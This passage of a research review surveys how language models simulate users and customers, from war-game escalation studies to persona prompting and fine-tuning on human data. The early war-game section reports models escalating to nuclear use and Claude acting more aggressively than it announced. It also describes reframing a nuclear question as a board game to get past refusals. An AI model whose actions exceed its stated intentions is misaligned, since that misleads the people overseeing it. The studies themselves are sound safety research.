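Models released since then still make aggressive choices. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 crises. On each turn, a model announced what it intended to do and separately chose what it would actually do from a ladder of 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

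No model chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder, even when losing. The mildest option they used was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%.

Announcements were recorded separately from actions, so the two can be compared. At low levels of conflict, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. In the middle of the escalation ladder, where nuclear use begins, its actions went further than its announcements 70% of the time. Judged by its statements alone, Claude would have seemed much more restrained than it was.

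When GPT-5.2 had no deadline, its behaviour fit the claim that tuned models de-escalate. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games and lost all four of its contests against the other models. In one game between two copies of GPT-5.2, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, although one was slowly losing territory. With a deadline, however, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won six of eight contests. In one of these games, it described a set of nuclear strikes as "strictly limited to military targets".

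Payne suggests that RLHF gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation that the threat of certain defeat could overcome, but adds that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. There were few games and no human players.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on a much larger scale, collecting about 380,000 answers to single multiple-choice questions. In the crisis scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear force ranged from 8% for ERNIE 4.5 to 23% for GLM-4.7. Almost all of these were threats, and every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers.

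A model that was restrained on one question wasn't necessarily restrained on another. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended both no escalation (58%) and nuclear use (1.9%) more often than any other model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models did.

Answers also varied between runs of the same prompt. All five runs agreed on only 43% of crisis prompts, and 24% of prompts produced both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. GPT-4o varied far less on repeated survey questions. Jensen and colleagues shuffled the options on every run, which is known to change models' answers, so some of the variation may come from the shuffling rather than from uncertainty about the crisis.

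The fixed options can also make a model look more or less conciliatory than it is. When the team added "None of the above" to a sample of arms-control questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers and proposed conditional cooperation each of those times. If "cooperate" and "do not cooperate" had been the only options, some of those answers would have counted as refusals.

The most extreme results come from *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), in which a model makes one decision in the last round of a game. The model advises a nuclear-armed country whose leaders expect it to win. The opponent has no nuclear weapons and can't retaliate, so launching guarantees victory. The table shows how often each model launched when prompted in English, depending on whether its side was losing, level or winning.

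| Model | Losing | Level | Already winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 88% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3 and Qwen3-Max | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic board game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. Given much the same choice in the game, Sonnet launched 93% of the time. The prompt also left out civilians and ethics, and a human player might well launch in a board game too.

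Small changes in the prompt had large effects on how often Sonnet launched. When it was already winning, it never launched with a Japanese prompt, but launched 40% of the time with an English one. Adding an instruction to reason in English raised that rate to 93%. With an instruction to reason in Japanese instead, it was 37%.

All three studies tested GPT-5.2. It used nuclear weapons in few of Payne's open-ended games, recommended using them in under 2% of its answers in Jensen and colleagues' study, and launched them in all of Touchent's English runs. The model's behavior clearly depends heavily on the game's rules and the instructions, so a developer can't treat its restraint in one test as a fixed trait.

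### Why polite models make aggressive choices

One possible reason is that the model is accommodating a different party in each case. A simulated customer usually receives the airline agent's messages where a chat assistant would receive its user's. If training has taught the model to accommodate whoever writes there, it will accommodate Dana's opponent. In a war game, the model's instructions come from a government that wants to win, and the opponent is only part of the description, so accommodating the user means attacking the opponent.

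None of these studies tests this explanation, but a simple experiment could. Researchers could give a model the airline's offer as a direct message in one version and as part of a briefing from Dana's lawyer in the other. If the model accepts poor offers more often in the direct version, it is probably treating the opponent as its user.

The answer format may also matter. Raters and reward models can mark down threats and insults in a written reply, but a model that selects "use of conventional force" by giving the option's letter writes neither. Training that mostly changes wording could therefore leave such choices largely unchanged. The results suggest it has some effect on them, since GPT-4 launched no nuclear attacks, while the base model's rate was 7%.

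Wording and choice are also related. In Touchent's 30 English runs where Sonnet was already winning, it launched in 1 of the 13 runs whose reasoning used moral language and in 11 of the other 17. The reasoning may have influenced the decision, or something else may have caused both.

Part of the remaining disagreement comes from what researchers compare tuned models with. Suppose, for illustration, that a base model chooses violence in 12% of its actions, a tuned model in 3% and human experts in 1%. Training would have made the model much more peaceful but left it more aggressive than people. The comparison with GPT-4-Base tests the effect of training, while the comparison with 214 experts tests realism. The three studies from 2026 include neither a base model nor human players. They show that tuned models can choose aggressive actions, but not whether training changed how likely they were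 to do so, or whether people would have chosen differently.

For Dana, a tester should measure wording and decisions separately by recording how often she is polite or hostile, how often she accepts the first offer, and how often she walks away. These measures may not change together. For example, a prompt that permits toxic language could make Dana ruder without making her less likely to take a small voucher. The tester should also vary the airline's offer, because a realistic customer accepts a full refund more readily than a small voucher.

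## Correcting the shift with prompts and personas

Most people who build a simulated customer can't retrain the underlying model, but they can change its instructions. Asking for a distribution of answers or varying a question's wording can help with surveys, but neither method produces the messages Dana would write to the airline. For conversations, the options range from a one-line instruction to be curt to an automated search that runs thousands of test conversations.

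### Telling the model to be curt or hostile

A one-line instruction is easy to add and changes a model's wording, but its effect on realism is less predictable. When Seshadri and colleagues limited a simulator's politeness, the simulator matched some groups of customers better and others worse. A longer prompt with instructions to push back and show frustration lowered GPT-5 mini's overall match with people on τ-bench.

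Getting the right amount of hostility is even harder. In *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations*, Fidone, Passaro and Guidotti (2026) built a simulated social network to compare ways of moderating abusive posts. They chose an "uncensored" version of the open model SOLAR-10B so that the simulated users could post abuse, and gave each user a profile with an age, political leaning and personality traits. They then tried three prompts and compared the toxicity of the output, as scored by software, with that of real Reddit comments.

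| Prompt | Toxic posts and comments | KL divergence from real comments |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't mention toxic language | 0.03% | 1.37 |
| Allows toxic language | 27.43% | 0.57 |
| Tells the model to decide from the user's personality and the context | 8.12% | 0.07 |

The uncensored model wrote almost nothing toxic without permission, and far too much with it. The prompt that tied toxicity to the person and the situation worked best. Fidone and colleagues picked that prompt because it fitted the Reddit data, so the close fit isn't an independent test. The prompts also differed in whether the model could choose its own topic, which may explain part of the difference in their results.

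Even with the best prompt, agreeableness and toxicity were more strongly correlated in the simulation (−0.32) than among real users (−0.18). A prompt can therefore produce about the right amount of abuse overall while assigning too much of it to simulated people with disagreeable profiles.

Real hostility also depends on what the other person does. *Designing Synthetic Discussion Generation Systems* (Tsirmpas, Androutsopoulos and Pavlopoulos, 2026) used six tuned open models to simulate online discussions in which each participant had a 30% chance of being a troll. A simple prompt made the trolls toxic, though sometimes in a stereotyped way. The other participants, prompted only to behave like humans, did not respond to toxicity with toxicity, however many trolls there were.

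Tsirmpas and colleagues then told the ordinary participants to respond to toxic comments. The participants' toxicity now rose with the number of trolls, but even with no trolls it was higher than it had been without the instruction. In four of the six models, the instruction also made the variety of wording within a discussion less like that of human discussions. Qwen 7B came closest to human variety but was poor at producing toxicity, and only Llama 8B became steadily more toxic as a discussion went on.

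Anyone who tells Dana to be angry should therefore also test her with an agent who gives her everything she wants. If she is still furious, the prompt has overcorrected.

Some models abandon the role altogether. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) reports that closed models playing users in distress often broke character after a harmful reply and flagged the content rather than answering as the user. The study used the open model Qwen3.6-27B instead. Testers should search transcripts for such breaks before calculating anything else, because they could distort every average.

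### Writing a life history

A longer description might reduce the influence of the assistant's habits. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) reports that detailed profiles based on real people reduced a model's own bias on personality tests, for instance by raising an extremely low neuroticism score to a moderate one. Synthetic profiles didn't have the same effect.

The source of the details matters because a model writing a life history can make it overly cheerful. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) finds that personas become more positive as models add detail, often mentioning things like education and work, and that this skews the simulated answers. If a model invents Dana's past, she may end up with a fulfilling career and a supportive family, which gives the model playing her little basis for making her short with anyone. One quick check is to score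 the persona's sentiment before using it.

Asking for an extreme character can cause other distortions. *The Personality Trap* (2026) finds that several models produced far too many LGBTQ+ and non-binary personas when psychoticism, a trait associated with aggression and lack of empathy, was set to its maximum. A request for a very hostile customer may therefore also change the customer's gender identity or sexual orientation, introducing a harmful stereotype.

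There is less evidence that life histories improve conversation. Adding personal details barely helped models predict people's choices in Psych-201. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025), which tested nine open models, reports that persona descriptions did not make text more realistic and sometimes made it easier to identify as AI-written. This fits the earlier finding that personas change a model's questionnaire answers more than its replies in conversation. To see whether Dana's history has any effect, a tester can swap it for another customer's and check whether her messages change.

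### Showing the model real messages

Examples of how real people write did somewhat better in the same test, making the text modestly more realistic. Retrieving relevant context for each reply also brought modest gains in realism. After all the team's adjustments, a classifier could still identify AI-written text with 70–80% accuracy.

The team also found that sounding human and matching what people meant were competing goals. If Dana's prompt contains ten real complaints, she may learn to leave out capital letters but still ask for something a real customer wouldn't. She may also copy the examples. Two warning signs are that their phrases keep appearing in her messages and that her complaint drifts towards their subject. A tester should keep some real messages out of the prompt to compare with hers.

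### A curt customer in two versions

An adjective such as "curt" leaves the model to work out how a curt person writes. *Back in Style* (Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues, 2026) tested a more explicit method with eight customer personas. One version of each persona used adjectives, a description and sample phrases. The other version specified a level, from none to high, for features such as hedging, politeness and questions, and added rules against assistant habits.

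They then checked whether personas with a higher setting for a feature showed more of it. A score of 1 means the order was exactly right, and 0 means the settings made no difference. Compared with adjectives, explicit levels and rules raised the score from 0.15 to 0.57 for GPT-5 mini and from 0.24 to 0.63 for Claude Opus 5. The Gemini and Gemma models stayed near 0 with both versions, so a persona that works on one model may do nothing on another. In a separate test on GPT-5 mini, removing the rules lowered the score from 0.62 to 0.49, still far above the 0.18 for adjectives.

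Politeness barely changed, and when the models were polite, they tended to repeat "Thank you so much!" The score also measures only the order of the personas, so all eight could be more polite than any real customer and the score would still be 1. The study had no human customers to compare them with.

Brief customers were especially hard to tell apart from the other personas. One example is the "busy multitasker", whose style consists mostly of leaving things out. This may partly be a limit of the test, which compares short runs of letters and finds few distinctive ones in plain writing, so it is safer to measure brevity directly.

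For Dana, the cheapest version is a bare instruction:

> You are Dana. The airline has refused you a refund. You are curt and impatient.

A fuller version gives her a motive, a limit to her patience and rules for withholding information:

> You are Dana. The airline owes you $240, and you need it by Friday for rent, so a voucher is no use to you. You are typing on your phone at work, usually fewer than ten words at a time. Give your booking reference only when the agent asks for it. Answer one question per message. Don't give your bank details until the agent confirms your refund. After three replies that get you no further, ask for a manager. If the next reply doesn't help either, write END and leave. If the agent offers the full refund, take it.

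The persona's motive determines what she will accept, which the word "impatient" leaves open. Her limit makes her behaviour depend on what the agent does. The prompt gives her an explicit option to end the conversation because models rarely stop talking on their own. When Tsirmpas and colleagues let simulated participants stay silent, the participants still replied 97.3% of the time.

A tester could compare the two versions by running each 50 times with a scripted agent who solves the problem quickly and 50 times with one who keeps asking for details Dana has already given. The table lists faults to look for.

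| Measure | Possible fault with the bare instruction | Possible fault with the fuller persona |
|---|---|---|
| Message length and politeness markers | Curt first message, then a return to courtesy | The same stock phrases in every conversation |
| When she gives the booking reference | In her first message | Never, even when the agent asks |
| Response to a voucher and to a full refund | Accepts the voucher, rudely | Refuses both |
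| Difference between the two agents | Equally rude to both | Leaves the helpful agent too |
| Turn at which she gives up | Never gives up | Gives up at exactly the same point every time |

The company's own chat records are the best standard for the first four rows. They are essential for the last row, because only they show how much real customers' patience varies. Without them, the people who played customers on τ-bench offer a rough guide. These people showed impatience mostly through short messages. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* reports that the default simulator used emotional words such as "frustrated" about twelve times as often as they did. However, the Kuaishou records suggest that customers with real complaints may be angrier than people playing customers.

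### Personas found by automated search

In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, a program generates such personas, and a language model repeatedly rewrites the program to make the simulated customers more like real ones.

The program starts with four behaviours: terse, skeptical, frustrated and ambiguous. For each task, a language model proposes up to ten customers at once and chooses which of the behaviours each one has. It then expands each customer into an instruction of about 200 words, which goes after the simulator's usual prompt. The customer's goal and private facts are supposed to stay the same.

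Each simulated customer talks to the same agent, and software reduces the conversation to 19 numbers, including words per message, politeness and how early the customer gives identifying details. The search tries to raise a weighted average of two scores. The first is *human-likeness*, the probability that a classifier gives to the conversation being human, after training on real conversations and on the default simulator's. The second is *coverage*:

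coverage = 1 − (a + b) / 2d, with a minimum of 0

Here a is the average distance from each human conversation to the nearest simulated one, b is the average distance from each simulated conversation to the nearest human one, and d is the average distance between human conversations. If all ten simulated customers are furious, b may be small, because some real customers are furious. But a will be large, because the calm and forgetful real customers have no simulated counterpart.

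After each round, a language model comments on the most and least human-like conversations, and Gemini 3 Flash edits the program, including its list of behaviours. The search keeps several good programs that balance the two scores differently and runs for up to 70 rounds.

The table gives the results on airline tasks with DeepSeek-V3.1 playing the customer. Behavioural match is the average of the Dice scores for communication style, information, clarification and reaction to errors.

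| Customers | Behavioural match | Human-likeness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default simulator | 56.2 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Ten personas from a single prompt | 48.1 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Program before the search | 55.2 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Program after the search | 70.8 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| People | 88.0 | 0.93 | 0.58 |

The search closed a little under half the gap in behavioural match. Simply asking a model for ten varied personas increased variety but moved the average further from people, so the match was worse than the default simulator's. The evolved customers' coverage is slightly higher than people's, but each task had ten simulated conversations and only three human ones. Coverage increases with the number of conversations, so the higher figure doesn't mean that the evolved customers vary more.

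The friction didn't depend on the starting list. On retail tasks, a search that began with polite, forthcoming, trusting and patient customers ended with slightly better scores than one that began with difficult customers.

Human judges took the evolved retail customers for people 80.4% of the time, compared with 80.0% for real people and 46.5% for the default simulator. But the classifier could still separate evolved customers from real people fairly well. The evolved customers' opening messages averaged 13 words, compared with 20 for people and 72 for the default simulator, so the search had overshot and made them too short. Their average politeness almost matched people's, but the distribution of politeness across conversations still differed from people's by a TVD of 0.31.

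The team also trained an agent on conversations that included evolved customers and compared it with an agent trained only on the default simulator in 239 live chats, about 120 per agent. The first agent succeeded in 36.4% of its chats and the second in 29.5%, but chance could easily produce a gap of that size with so few chats. The participants saw suggestion cards that usually included a way to doubt or push back, which may have made them behave more like the evolved customers than ordinary users would.

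This method still needs human data, in this case 495 conversations for the airline and retail tasks. It changes only the prompt, so it works with a closed model. But a company without chat records would have no target for the search.

### When every customer is difficult in the same way

A prompt can correct the average tone of simulated customers without making them more varied. Suppose that half of an airline's real customers give up after two unhelpful replies and half after eight, while every simulated customer gives up after five. The averages match, but an agent that gives four unhelpful replies before solving the problem will lose half of the real customers and none of the simulated ones.

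This is the danger of caricature. Each angry Dana may be convincing when read alone, so a tester can see the problem only by comparing many of them. Comparing the variation within each customer with the variation between customers, as in the Kuaishou study, would reveal it.

The coverage score is meant to prevent caricature, but caricature can still return, as in one of the evolved programs published in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*. Its prompt for expanding a persona calls for a description of how each customer will "frustrate the agent's desire for a quick resolution". In a sample set of ten customers for a jacket exchange, the jobs and moods vary, but two customers obstruct the agent in ways that contradict their own settings. One is a meticulous legal clerk who is set to provide everything in his first message, but whose written instructions have him withhold his email address. The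 persona of a software engineer in a hurry contains the same contradiction.

Another customer in the set is told to "forget" that he wants a half-zip jacket. If he never mentions it, the agent can't complete the exchange correctly, and its score falls even though it made no mistake. Testers should check that a competent human agent could finish the task using only what the customer reveals.

Coverage also doesn't measure how common each kind of customer is. It depends only on the nearest match, so a set in which five of ten customers are furious can score well even if one real customer in a hundred is. Estimating a success rate requires the right proportions too. For Dana, this means replacing the fixed limit of two unhelpful replies with a real customer's limit, and taking the message length and the habit of withholding details from the same customer's record. Drawing each trait separately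 could produce combinations that few real customers have, and *The Personality Trap* cites earlier work in which unlikely combinations of traits made simulated personas less accurate.

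## Correcting the shift by training on human data

Prompts and personas don't change a model's weights, but training on human data does. For example, an airline with thousands of real complaint chats can train the model on what its customers wrote. The usual method is supervised fine-tuning. Developers use the same method to make assistants, but with different examples. Here the examples come from people who were making a choice, answering a survey or complaining, and who mostly weren't trying to be helpful.

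### Choices before training

A developer can start from a base model, whose text is already closer to human text, or from a tuned model, which is better at following a description of the task. Neither is better for every task. *Flipping the Dialogue* found that starting from a base model worked better for imitating people who chat with an assistant. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, got slightly better predictions of survey percentages by starting from a tuned model.

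The records have to contain the behaviour being simulated. Survey answers about fairness won't teach a model how Dana types, and complaint chats contain nothing from passengers who never complain. What customers write in a chat also depends on the agent they are talking to. Customers used to a slow agent may write differently to a quick one, so a simulator trained on old chats could become less realistic as the agent improves.

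Training can imitate individual answers or match the percentages. Imitation might seem bound to favour the most common answer, but it isn't. When many people have answered the same prompt, the average penalty in training is

average of −ln q(answer) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

where p is the distribution of people's answers, q is the model's, and H is the entropy in natural logarithms. H(p) doesn't depend on the model, so the penalty is lowest when q equals p. In the voucher example, the overconfident model scored 1.23 and an accurate one 0.67, and the difference of 0.56 is the KL divergence. Imitating varied human answers therefore pushes a model towards the human spread. When SFT narrows a chat model's answers, a likely reason is that the examples all come in one assistant's voice.

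A developer can train a model to match percentages directly using only published poll results, without individual records. This rarely works for conversations, because hardly any two customers write the same message at the same point. For conversations, the developer has to train the model to imitate single messages or reward it for some feature of the whole conversation.

The test data need as much care as the training data. If a customer has complained three times and two of her chats are in the training set, testing on the third mostly measures how well the model remembers her. *Flipping the Dialogue* avoided this by putting all of a user's conversations in the same split. But an airline that wants to know how customers will react to a new baggage fee also has to hold out whole kinds of complaint, because a model that does well with new people may still do poorly with new problems.

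### Records of experiments

The best-known model of this kind is Centaur, which *Centaur* (2024) presents as a foundation model of human cognition. Its developers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments, collected in Psych-101, the predecessor of Psych-201. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) applies the same recipe to models as small as 135 million parameters. It explains that the training penalty counts only the participants' responses, so the model learns to predict what the person did next from the instructions and earlier trials.

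Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on Psych-201 tasks that it hadn't trained on and found that it predicted people better, by an average of d = 0.28 (standard error 0.10). The true gain is probably between about 0.08 and 0.48. They found an average loss of 0.11 from instruction tuning. The two averages come from different sets of tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that further training can increase fidelity as well as reduce it.

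The gain came on the kind of task Centaur was trained on, predicting a person's next choice from their earlier ones. It may not carry over to SimBench, the benchmark by Hu and colleagues, where a model must predict how a group's answers are distributed without seeing any earlier choices. An airline could therefore use a model like Centaur to predict the next decision of a passenger whose earlier choices it has on record, but it has less reason to trust the model's estimate of the percentage of passengers who would take a voucher.

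Psych-101 contains little information about differences between individuals. *Centaur* lists personality, age and social background among the information its developers would like to add, though Binz and colleagues later found that such details barely improved prediction. A record of the same person's behaviour in another situation may be more useful. For example, the way a passenger handled a lost suitcase may predict her reply to a voucher better than her age does. In *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) followed 591 people across 12 tasks and trained a model to predict what each person would do in one task from what they had done in another. The model predicted new participants' behaviour better than Centaur did, both within a task and across tasks, though some of that advantage may come from training on these particular tasks.

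### Survey answers

Cao and colleagues trained seven models to match whole distributions of answers from the World Values Survey. For each question and country, they trained the model to reduce the KL divergence between the probabilities it gave to the answer letters and the percentages of people who chose each answer. They trained on 46 countries and 150 questions, and held out other countries and questions for testing.

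The table gives the results for the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B. The score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so a score of 1 is a perfect match.

| Test set | Base, before | Base, after | Tuned, before | Tuned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New African countries, familiar questions | 0.768 | 0.858 | 0.650 | 0.881 |
| Familiar countries, new questions | 0.749 | 0.770 | 0.585 | 0.777 |
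| New African countries, new questions | 0.759 | 0.773 | 0.589 | 0.783 |
| Average of all five test sets | 0.765 | 0.812 | 0.613 | 0.823 |

New countries were fairly easy, but the models had trouble with new questions. Most of the tuned model's apparently large gain on new questions only brings it up to the base model's level before training on human data. The base model itself improved by about 0.02.

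Cao and colleagues also replaced the country in each prompt with a random one. The trained version of the tuned model still averaged 0.786, so most of its improvement came from learning how people in general answer such questions, and only a small part from learning how countries differ. All the models, trained or not, predicted smaller differences between countries than the survey found. An airline could use this method to extend an existing questionnaire to a new market, but it would have much less reason to trust the results for a question it had never asked.

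#### How much data restores the spread

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured spread by the chance that two answers to the same prompt are identical. For a fixed list of answers, this collision probability is

C(p) = Σ pᵢ²

One measure of variety is how often two of the model's answers match, divided by how often two people's answers match. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers vary as much as people's do, a higher ratio means they vary too little, and a lower one means they vary too much. In the invented airline survey, two passengers give the same answer 24.5% of the time. Model A uses only two of the answers, and its answers match 54.5% of the time, for a ratio of 2.2. Model B has a ratio of 1 even though it assigns the passengers' percentages to the answers in reverse order, so the ratio doesn't show whether the answers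 are right.

One study fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models on individual answers to three large surveys, with each respondent's demographic group in the prompt. Before training, three of the models had typical ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. After training on more than about 3,000 examples, all four came within 10% of the human level on every survey. The improvement also held when the models were compared with respondents left out of training.

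Smaller datasets could do harm. The fourth model, Qwen3.5-2B, began close to the right spread, but early training pushed its ratio on one American survey to 2.22 before it recovered. One possible reason is random variation between training runs. Suppose that one run puts the probability of refusing the voucher at 80% and another puts it at 40%. The average is the correct 60%, but the collision probabilities are 0.68 and 0.52, which average 0.60, compared with 0.52 for humans. The typical model is therefore too narrow, even though the errors in the two probabilities cancel when averaged.

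Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap closes as the model approaches the human distribution:

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p ‖ q)

If the KL divergence is 0.01, the two collision probabilities can differ by at most 0.1. This fits the earlier point that imitation does not inherently favor the most common answer.

A model's output can also be too varied. When the team asked for solutions to programming problems, both Qwen models wrote more varied programs than people had submitted, while both Gemma models wrote less varied ones. Training on human solutions moved all four towards the human level. A developer who raises the temperature because they assume every model lacks variety could therefore make a simulation worse.

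#### The right spread in the wrong places

Most tests of simulated surveys use results that a model may have seen in training. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, ruled this out by registering GPT-4.1's predictions for 22 questions before the 2026 Baltimore Area Survey began. They built each simulated respondent from one real participant in the 2025 survey, including that person's answers to 258 questions. They also fine-tuned two versions of GPT-4.1, one on the 2024 survey and one on the 2025 survey, each with 85 respondents for training and 15 for validation.

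With answers on a scale from 0 to 1, the average variance was 0.06 for the original model and 0.09 for both fine-tuned versions, compared with 0.10 for people. The fine-tuned versions were also better at predicting which questions would divide people most.

But the full distributions of answers still differed from the human ones. A statistical test found a difference on 20 of the 22 questions for the original model, 21 for one fine-tuned version and all 22 for the other. With more than a thousand respondents on each side, the test detects even small differences, but some of these were large. It measures the distance between two distributions on a scale from 0 to 1. Fine-tuning roughly halved the distance on the question of how hard it would be to find an equivalent home, from 0.46 to between 0.21 and 0.25. But the distance increased on the question of how many neighbours people knew by name,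 from 0.34 to 0.42 in one version and 0.53 in the other.

Fine-tuning didn't improve predictions of average answers either. Their rank correlation with the actual averages was 0.71 for the original model and 0.69 and 0.64 for the fine-tuned ones. Bafna and colleagues conclude that a prompt is enough if you only want to know which draft questions will get high or low answers. That advice depends on having a prompt as rich as theirs, and few airlines have 258 earlier answers from each passenger.

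### Conversations

*Flipping the Dialogue* presents UserLM, a model trained on the user's side of conversations between people and ChatGPT. Each training example contains a summary of what the user wanted and the conversation so far, and the model must write the user's next message or end the conversation. GPT-4o wrote the summaries from about 344,000 conversations. The summaries leave out details because a simulator that receives a complete specification tends to just repeat it.

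The team measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely word fragments a model is choosing between. On conversations from a different dataset, the 8-billion-parameter UserLM had a perplexity of 7.4. The base model it started from scored 40.9 with the same summaries, and the ordinary instruction-tuned version scored 36.3. Using a base model was therefore not enough by itself, but training from one gave better results than training from an instruction-tuned model at both sizes the team tried. The larger instruction-tuned model was a worse starting point than the smaller one, with a perplexity of 27.3 after training against 18.5.

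| | GPT-4o as the user | UserLM-8B | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words in first messages | 74.4 | 94.6 | 94.0 |
| Ending the conversation where the real user did (100 is perfect) | 1.4 | 63.5 | – |
| Keeping to the original request when the assistant suggests something else | 71.0% | 94.7% | – |

The last row has no human figure, and a higher percentage isn't necessarily more realistic. Dana might well accept a seat on another flight if the agent offered one.

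Replacing a GPT-4o simulated user with UserLM also lowered GPT-4o's score as the assistant, from 74.6% to 57.4% on 65 mathematics and programming tasks. *Flipping the Dialogue* treats the lower score as more realistic, but the test had no human users to confirm this. UserLM revealed about 76% of the information in the task, somewhat less than the GPT simulators, and often added its own demands, such as a name for the function. Real users do both, but an assistant can also fail because a small simulator has garbled the task.

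#### When good imitation produces the wrong outcome

*TRACER* shows why imitating one message at a time may not be enough. It uses chats between merchants and customers on a mobile app, where a chat succeeds if the customer leaves contact details. In a test set balanced between successes and failures, 51.2% of real customers left their details. A 7-billion-parameter model trained only to imitate customers' messages did so 12.2% of the time.

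Small errors at each turn can add up to a gap of this size. Suppose customers have to stay for six turns before they give a phone number. If 10% of the remaining customers leave at each turn, 53% stay for all six, compared with 12% if 30% leave at each turn.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning on whole conversations. The reward depended on whether the simulated customer ended with the same level of interest as the real one, and whether their interest rose and fell in a similar order, allowing for differences in pace. Claude 4.5 Sonnet estimated the real customers' interest at each turn, so the target is partly based on a model's estimates. The success rate rose to about 50%, and the share of conversations with the correct outcome rose from 58% to 79%.

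Human judges who saw a real and a simulated conversation side by side identified the real one over 98% of the time when a general-purpose model played the customer. They did so 61.8% of the time with the imitation-only version and 49.5% of the time with the final version, which is no better than guessing. The imitation-only customers sounded nearly human but made quite unrealistic decisions, so a test of wording alone would have overstated how realistic they were.

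Among the untrained models, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro left contact details in 79.7% of its chats and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in only 5.8%. A model prompted to play a customer can evidently leave them too often or too rarely. Training on outcomes can correct either error, but it requires records of how each conversation ended.

#### Clients who hold back

Records of therapy are much harder to get. *Beyond Compliance* explains that clients' resistance rarely appears in public datasets because ethical limits and editing for privacy keep it out. To build ResistClient, a simulated client, the researchers used DeepSeek-V3.2 to search 1,849 counselling sessions in Chinese for points where a counsellor's remark might provoke resistance. The model then rewrote the client's next reply, and up to three further turns, to show reactions such as avoidance or defensiveness. Professional counsellors checked the labels.

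The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to imitate these clients. They then used reinforcement learning, with experts' ratings as the reward, to improve the reasoning it writes before each reply. When the untrained model resisted, it agreed with the labelled data 37% of the time. Agreement rose to 64% after imitation and 70% after both stages, compared with 59% for a prompted GPT-5.1. The untrained model also resisted more often than the trained one, so its main fault on this test was resisting at the wrong times.

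The labels came from the same rewriting process as the training data, so these percentages measure agreement with a theory of resistance as DeepSeek applied it. Expert counsellors rated ResistClient's full sessions as more realistic than those of three other simulators (2.39 out of 3, against 2.01 for the next best). But there were only four counsellors, all working with Chinese material, and clients elsewhere may resist in other ways. For a therapist in training, ResistClient is probably better than a simulated client who confides everything at once. It's less clear that it counts as a model trained on human data, since a language model wrote the most important part of that data.

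### Training an assistant against a simulated user

Similarity to people is only an indirect measure of a simulator's value to a company that wants a better agent. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested this value directly by training copies of one small assistant with reinforcement learning, each against a different simulated user, and keeping everything else the same. The main simulators all used Qwen2.5 14B. Some were only given a prompt, and one was trained on real users' messages to ChatGPT.

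They then compared each trained assistant with the original. The first column of results comes from WildBench, where AI judges assess responses to difficult real requests. The second comes from a study in which 283 people worked on a piece of writing with two assistants side by side.

| Simulated user in training | Wins against the original, WildBench | Wins against the original, people |
|---|---|---|
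| Prompt only | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Prompt and a real first message | 59.9% | – |
| Prompt and a persona | 61.3% | – |
| Fine-tuned on real messages | 68.4% | 58.1% |

People saw no difference between the original assistant and the one trained against a prompted user. They preferred the assistant trained against the fine-tuned user, which also beat the one trained against the prompted user 57.3% of the time. The study with people left out the two better prompted simulators, so it can't show how much a good persona would have reduced that advantage.

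The assistant trained against the plain prompted simulated user scored 88.5 out of 100 with that user, but 72.9 with the fine-tuned one. The assistant trained against the fine-tuned user scored 88.7 with the prompted user and 82.5 with the fine-tuned one. A developer who tested both assistants only with the prompted user would see almost no difference between them.

Making the simulator larger helped only if it was fine-tuned on human data. With a fine-tuned simulator of 32 billion parameters, the assistant's win rate on WildBench rose to 75.0%, while a larger and newer model that was only prompted to act as the user brought no significant gain. The benefits were greatest in creative writing, role-play and editing, and not significant in mathematics and programming, where the way the user writes matters less.

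These assistants had 3 billion parameters and did open-ended tasks. WildBench's requests also come from the same collection of chats as the fine-tuned simulator's training data, which may favour that simulator, although the people in the writing study had no connection to that collection. No one has tested whether an airline's agent would gain as much. Refund disputes seem closer to editing than to mathematics, since a correct answer is of little use if the agent can't get the booking reference from Dana.

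### What training costs

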